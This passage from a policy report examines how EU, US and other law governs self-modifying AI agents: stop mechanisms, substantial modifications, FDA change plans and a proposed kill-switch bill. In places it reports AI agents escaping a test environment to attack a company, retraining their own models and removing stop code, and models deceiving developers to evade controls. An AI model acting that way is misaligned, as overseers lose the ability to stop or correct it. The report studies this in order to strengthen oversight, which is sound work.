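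The paper warns of a point beyond which more feedback may not restore an agent's ability to learn. In software, the loss isn't always permanent, because the operator may still have an earlier version that learns well. But ordinary performance tests wouldn't reveal that a rollback was needed, so the operator would have to repeat the teaching test regularly, even on versions that seemed to work perfectly.

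## What do laws and standards require?

Operators choose most of the safeguards described so far, but for some uses the law determines which changes need a new assessment and who must be able to stop the system. The European Union's AI Act and US medical device law have the most detailed rules for systems that change themselves. Both let a system change after release if its maker described the changes in advance.

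### Who the AI Act covers

The AI Act's relevant provisions apply to systems it classifies as high-risk. Such systems include stand-alone systems for uses such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, as well as AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops the system or sells it under its own name, but some fall on the deployer, which uses it.

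A coding agent that maintains billing software would probably not be high-risk. A similar agent that a company built to rank job applicants would be high-risk, and the company would be both its provider and its deployer.

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, delayed the rules partly because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. High-risk systems on the market before the rules apply to them are generally exempt until their design changes significantly, so an agent that makes such a change to itself could end its exemption.

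### What Article 14 requires

Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people who oversee it must be able to:

- understand its limits and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output, and disregard or reverse it
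- intervene, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve each self-modification, but a self-modification must not take away people's ability to understand or stop the system. If the applicant-ranking agent removed its own stop code while rewriting its harness, the new version would no longer comply. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its start) adds that a system should have built-in constraints it can't override, which is close to the idea of a protected core.

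Perez (2026) notes in *The Law of Stop* that the Act never defines a safe state. This is a serious gap for an agent that might be halfway through changing itself when someone presses stop. A sensible reading would be that the agent must end up on one complete, approved version with no changes pending, but the provider has to work that out alone.

Article 14 also leaves it unclear how well the overseers must perform, because it sets no minimum rate for catching errors. A provider could warn its reviewers about automation bias and still find that they miss most dangerous actions, as Anthropic's testers did. A regulator might then argue that the oversight wasn't effective. Article 14 does require two people to confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for uses such as policing and border control, but there is no similar rule for changes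 to the system itself.

Deployers must suspend a high-risk system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed could be dangerous. Perez objects that the provider writes the instructions and deployers have no independent way to find the risks. Self-modification makes this problem worse, because the instructions may describe a version of the system that no longer exists.

National authorities can order a provider to correct, withdraw or recall a dangerous system, but they may not press the stop button that Article 14 requires. They can give the provider up to 15 working days to comply. An agent that changes daily could replace the version under investigation several times in that period, so the provider should stop the agent from modifying itself as soon as an investigation begins.

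### When a change creates a new system

Before selling or using a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out when the provider must repeat it, which is after any "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change made after release that meets both of these conditions:

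1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the original assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the system's intended purpose.

The size of the change doesn't matter. Suppose the applicant-ranking agent writes "Gaps in employment usually mean poor performance" in its memory. This could make its rankings less accurate and more discriminatory, and so require a new assessment. Rewriting thousands of lines of its code so that it runs faster might not require one.

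The European Commission's *Recital 128* page describes the test slightly differently, as whether a change "may affect" compliance. The difference matters most for changes to weights. Under the recital's wording, almost any unplanned fine-tuning would need a new assessment, because its effects are hard to predict. Under Article 3(23), the provider could try to show by testing that compliance was unaffected. The article is binding, but courts use recitals to interpret it.

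Under Article 43(4), a change to a system that continues to learn isn't substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the original assessment and described it in the technical documentation. The Digital Omnibus amended other parts of Article 43, but its recitals include no mention of a change to this exemption.

The Act doesn't specify how precise the description must be. A description such as "the agent will improve itself" is very unlikely to qualify, because it would exempt every change. A plan to retrain the agent every month on newly labelled applications, by a fixed method and within stated error limits, is much more likely to qualify. According to the recital, the exemption covers systems that automatically adapt how they carry out their functions. That fits retraining better than it fits an agent writing itself a new tool, which may add a function that nobody assessed.

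For most stand-alone systems, the provider carries out the assessment itself, so it both sets the approved bounds and judges whether they are acceptable. The agent can't widen these bounds, but the provider may set them generously for commercial reasons.

A deployer can also become a provider without intending to. Perez explains that a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties, and the original provider no longer has them for that system. If a deployer let its copy of an agent make an unplanned change, the deployer could become responsible for a model it can't inspect.

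### Plans that the FDA authorises

US medical device law is more explicit about planned changes. A manufacturer normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In December 2022, Congress created an exception for changes in a predetermined change control plan that the FDA has already authorised.

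The FDA's guidance, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends that a plan contain:

- a description of the specific changes
- a protocol for making them, covering the data, the retraining method, the tests each new version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, including how the changes might interact

The guidance covers both changes that software makes automatically and changes that people install. It is only advice, but the limits of an authorised plan are binding. Changing the plan generally requires a new application, so neither the agent nor the manufacturer can widen those limits alone.

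Both regimes work like the approved bounds described earlier, but the FDA reviews the plan itself and recommends a much more specific description than the AI Act clearly requires. The FDA's approach is therefore a better model for self-modifying agents, although it suits a device with one narrow job better than a general-purpose agent whose useful changes are hard to predict.

### A diagnostic agent that goes beyond its plan

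Suppose a diagnostic agent checks adults' chest X-rays for pneumonia. Its plan allows retraining every three months on new images from three scanner models. The manufacturer may install a new version only if that version detects at least 92% of the cases in a reserved test set without raising more false alarms. The table shows how the two regimes would probably treat five proposals from the agent.

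| Proposal | EU AI Act | US device law |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain as planned and pass the test | Exempt, if the documentation describes the plan | Allowed without a new application |
| Retrain as planned but detect only 90% of cases | Not exempt | Not allowed under the plan |
| Add images from a fourth model of scanner | Not exempt; new assessment if it affects compliance | Outside the plan; new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness |
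| Retrain to read children's X-rays | New intended purpose, so a new assessment | New group of patients, so almost certainly a new application |
| Lower the pass mark to 88% | No longer the plan in the original assessment | A change to the plan, so generally a new application |

The fourth scanner is the hardest case. Going beyond the plan removes the exemption, but it doesn't automatically make the change substantial under the AI Act. The manufacturer has to find out what the change does, and it would have to test a retrained copy to do so, because retraining alters the weights. It could probably train that copy in isolation before seeking approval, since this doesn't change the device in use, provided that it's allowed to use the images for this purpose.

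The gate should hold the proposed change about children while the agent keeps reading adults' X-rays with its current version. The wait could last months. A radiologist's approval wouldn't be enough, because the hospital can't extend the manufacturer's authorisation. In the EU, a hospital that installed the change anyway could become the provider.

The agent may have proposed the change because the hospital was already sending it children's X-rays and it was missing cases. If so, refusing the change would not fix the problem, and the hospital should also stop sending it those X-rays immediately.

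The requirements in the AI Act column will apply only from August 2028. The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that lawmakers considered removing medical devices from the Act's direct high-risk requirements but decided against it, so manufacturers must meet those requirements as well as existing device law. However, the Digital Omnibus lets the European Commission limit duties under the Act where product law already gives equivalent protection, so the final rules for this agent could be simpler than the table suggests.

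### US proposals for stopping AI systems

Outside particular industries, the United States has no general law on stopping AI systems. In the July 2026 attack mentioned earlier, OpenAI agents escaped from an internal test and targeted the company Hugging Face. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported a bipartisan response days after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

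The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would apply to AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power. It would cover companies that offer such systems to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. The company with the coding agent would be far too small to be covered, but the developer of its model might be.

Covered companies would have to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off users, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. After a covered incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps. The company would have to preserve the weights and monitoring data and confirm that it had obeyed, and the government would check that it had. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but the order would stay in force in the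 meantime. Disobeying an order could cost up to $20 million a day.

The bill comes unusually close to addressing self-modification, because its definition of loss of control includes a system that alters its operating rules or safety restrictions without authorisation, or gains unauthorised access to its own weights. But the bill gives these as examples of a system pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. Irregular's kelp agent retrained its model while pursuing the goal it had been given. If a covered system did the same in ordinary use, its developer could argue that this wasn't a loss of control. The definition would be better if an unauthorised change counted as loss of control whatever goal the system was pursuing.

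The emergency power also has gaps. The Secretary could use it only after deciding that an incident had occurred, even if strong evidence suggested that one was imminent. The bill excludes events in "structured testing", but it is unclear whether the exclusion covers an incident that starts in a test and spreads outside it. The bill doesn't say who may approve a restart.

U.S. House of Representatives records show that the bill was introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9917. Perez reports that the House referred it to a subcommittee, and it had not become law by early October. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

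Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act (S.5061) would make National Security Agency review of models mandatory, with penalties, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). This would replace the voluntary access set up by a June 2026 presidential order. A review before release could catch a dangerous model, but it wouldn't cover changes an agent later made to itself unless the developer had to submit the changed version too.

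California's governor issued an executive order on AI on 18 September 2026. Such orders generally direct state agencies and don't create new duties for private companies. Perez, writing in October, found no AI-specific US law or order that gives anyone the power to halt a running system. California's existing law on frontier models requires developers to report certain incidents, including some in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but doesn't let the state stop the model.

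The federal government has nevertheless caused a shutdown. In June 2026, it used export controls to bar foreign nationals from using two Anthropic models. Anthropic couldn't separate its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing safeguards, and Anthropic restored full access on 1 July after training a filter to block that method. The shutdown worked, but the parties disagreed about what evidence justified it, and no published rule determined when it should end.

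### Which rules are binding

Many official documents recommend a way to stop AI systems, but few require one. Perez surveyed 40 laws, standards and company policies and found binding stop requirements in seven. Only three, from the EU, South Korea and Vietnam, target a running system. The others mostly restrict a service or its use.

| Instrument | Binding? | Relevance to stopping or changing a system |
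|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | A stop procedure, and a new assessment after substantial modification |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | No, though companies can use it to show compliance | Treats resistance to changed goals, and AI that improves AI by itself, as possible sources of lost control |
| FDA change control plans | The law and the authorised plan are; the guidance isn't | Changes within the plan need no new application |
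| South Korea's informatisation law | Yes | Agency heads can request an emergency shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people |
| Vietnam's AI law | Yes, since March 2026 | Developers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident, and authorities can require suspension |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Yes | Providers must stop illegal content, and regulators can suspend a service |
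| TC260's 2024 safety requirements | Not as law, though regulators assess services against them | No requirement to be able to stop a model |
| TC260's 2026 ethics guidelines | No | Maintain human control and set up ways to intervene in emergencies |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | No | Have working ways to override, disengage or deactivate a system |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not law | Shutdown capability and emergency orders |

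A 2024 document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, says providers "must follow" it, but it isn't a national standard. Its only suspension rule has providers cut off users who repeatedly enter illegal material. China's binding rules also mainly control information, and would do little about an agent that rewrote its own permissions without producing banned content.

IMDA's approval checkpoints and the NCSC's advice on agents are also voluntary. NIST's framework is still useful to an operator because it calls for a working mechanism, whereas much of the binding law regulates what happens after a failure. A contract can also make a voluntary standard binding between two companies.

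### How often anyone stops a harmful system

Perez argues that lawmakers have treated stopping an AI system as a matter of building a switch, when the usual problem is that no one has the legal authority to use it. To test this, Perez had two language models independently classify 1,400 incidents from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. Perez resolved the models' disagreements using rules fixed in advance and personal judgement, then excluded incidents in which AI had played only a minor part, which left 1,213.

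Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these incidents, or 80%. In 340 of the 972, someone could have stopped it but didn't. In the other 632, stopping it was possible in principle, but either the technology or the legal authority was missing.

| Type of system | Incidents | Share stopped | Legal authority missing | Technology missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not agentic | 883 | 17.6% | 467 | 71 |
| Assists a person's decision | 210 | 22.9% | 34 | 25 |
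| Agentic | 120 | 31.7% | 5 | 30 |
| All | 1,213 | 19.9% | 506 | 126 |

Legal authority was the missing element in 80% of the 632 cases, which supports Perez's claim. Of the 241 systems that were stopped, built-in technical cut-offs stopped only 32. Companies, regulators, courts and service providers stopped the rest.

But the 80% depends heavily on how Perez classified deepfakes and other AI-generated content that spreads on online platforms. Under the study's rules, these are legal gaps because the main thing missing is a duty to remove the content. One of the two models cited this rule in 331 of the 506 legal cases. Without those cases, the legal share would fall to 58%. The classification is defensible, but these cases have little to do with stopping an agent.

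For agentic systems, the result is the opposite. Technology was missing in 30 of 35 cases, as Perez acknowledges. This is weak evidence about coding agents, since 23 of the 30 cases involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents. The database also probably misses many successful stops, because people rarely report a harm that someone prevented. The figures are therefore a poor estimate of how often operators fail to stop self-modifying agents, but they are a good reason not to assume that only legal authority is missing.

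Perez's proposals address both problems. Everyone in a position to stop an agent, including the model's developer, the deployer and the companies that run the servers, would have to maintain the means to do so. In an emergency, a public authority could order them to act, but its orders would expire unless renewed and would state the conditions for restarting. The parties would also have to agree on a plan before deployment. This is sensible for an agent that depends on several companies, because existing EU duties mostly require those companies to notify one another and don't require anyone to confirm that the agent has stopped.

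A company that runs its coding agent on its own servers could do most of this without new legislation, because it already has the authority. Its problem is the technical one in the table's agentic row.

### Would these designs comply?

ARYA is a useful test case because it modifies itself and its makers present compliance as part of its design. Dobrin and Chmiel make one of its layers responsible for "safety enforcement, formal verification, and compliance", and list medical devices among the industries where its maker has deployed it. Suppose a manufacturer used ARYA to build the diagnostic agent.

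Several of ARYA's features would help with compliance. Its safety kernel fits the recital about built-in constraints. ARYA also stores the input data, model versions, parameters and intermediate calculations behind each output. Dobrin and Chmiel say it makes safety-critical decisions using rules, physics calculations and linear models instead of opaque neural networks. This would make it easier for overseers to interpret its output, as Article 14 requires, and for the manufacturer to document a change.

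The exemption for planned changes would be much harder to use for ARYA. ARYA generates candidate improvements by evolutionary search, its small models can reorganise themselves "as needed", and it learns which kinds of modification work best. A manufacturer could hardly describe all the possible results in advance. A regulator would also need to know the missing thresholds for widening ARYA's limits.

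Passing ARYA's five validation stages wouldn't solve this problem, because neither the EU nor the FDA treats a developer's automated checks as permission to go beyond an approved plan. The canary deployment that follows would make the problem worse by using the unapproved version on real patients. For the diagnostic agent, the manufacturer should write the authorised plan into the safety kernel's rules, so that ARYA can install planned changes automatically but can only propose others.

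So ARYA could help a manufacturer comply, but the architecture can't be compliant by itself, because the law applies to a particular system with a particular purpose, and someone has to assess that system. In *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, Goujon (2026) is more cautious about a similar design, which requires prior authorisation for every autonomous action. Goujon says the book has no value as a compliance standard and leaves work on the AI Act for later.

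Of the other designs in this report, Wu and colleagues' statistical gates fit a change plan best. A plan could specify the confirmation data, the pass mark and the total error budget, and a regulator could check all three. The test would have to cover every relevant legal requirement as well as accuracy. Ganesan's list of editable files would be less useful by itself because it restricts only where a change may occur.

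A stop mechanism with the five properties described earlier would go beyond what Article 14 explicitly requires. A stop button in the agent's own harness might satisfy the wording as long as it worked, but it would no longer comply if a self-modification broke it. The provider would therefore have to show that no permitted change could break the stop mechanism, which is much easier if the mechanism runs outside the agent.
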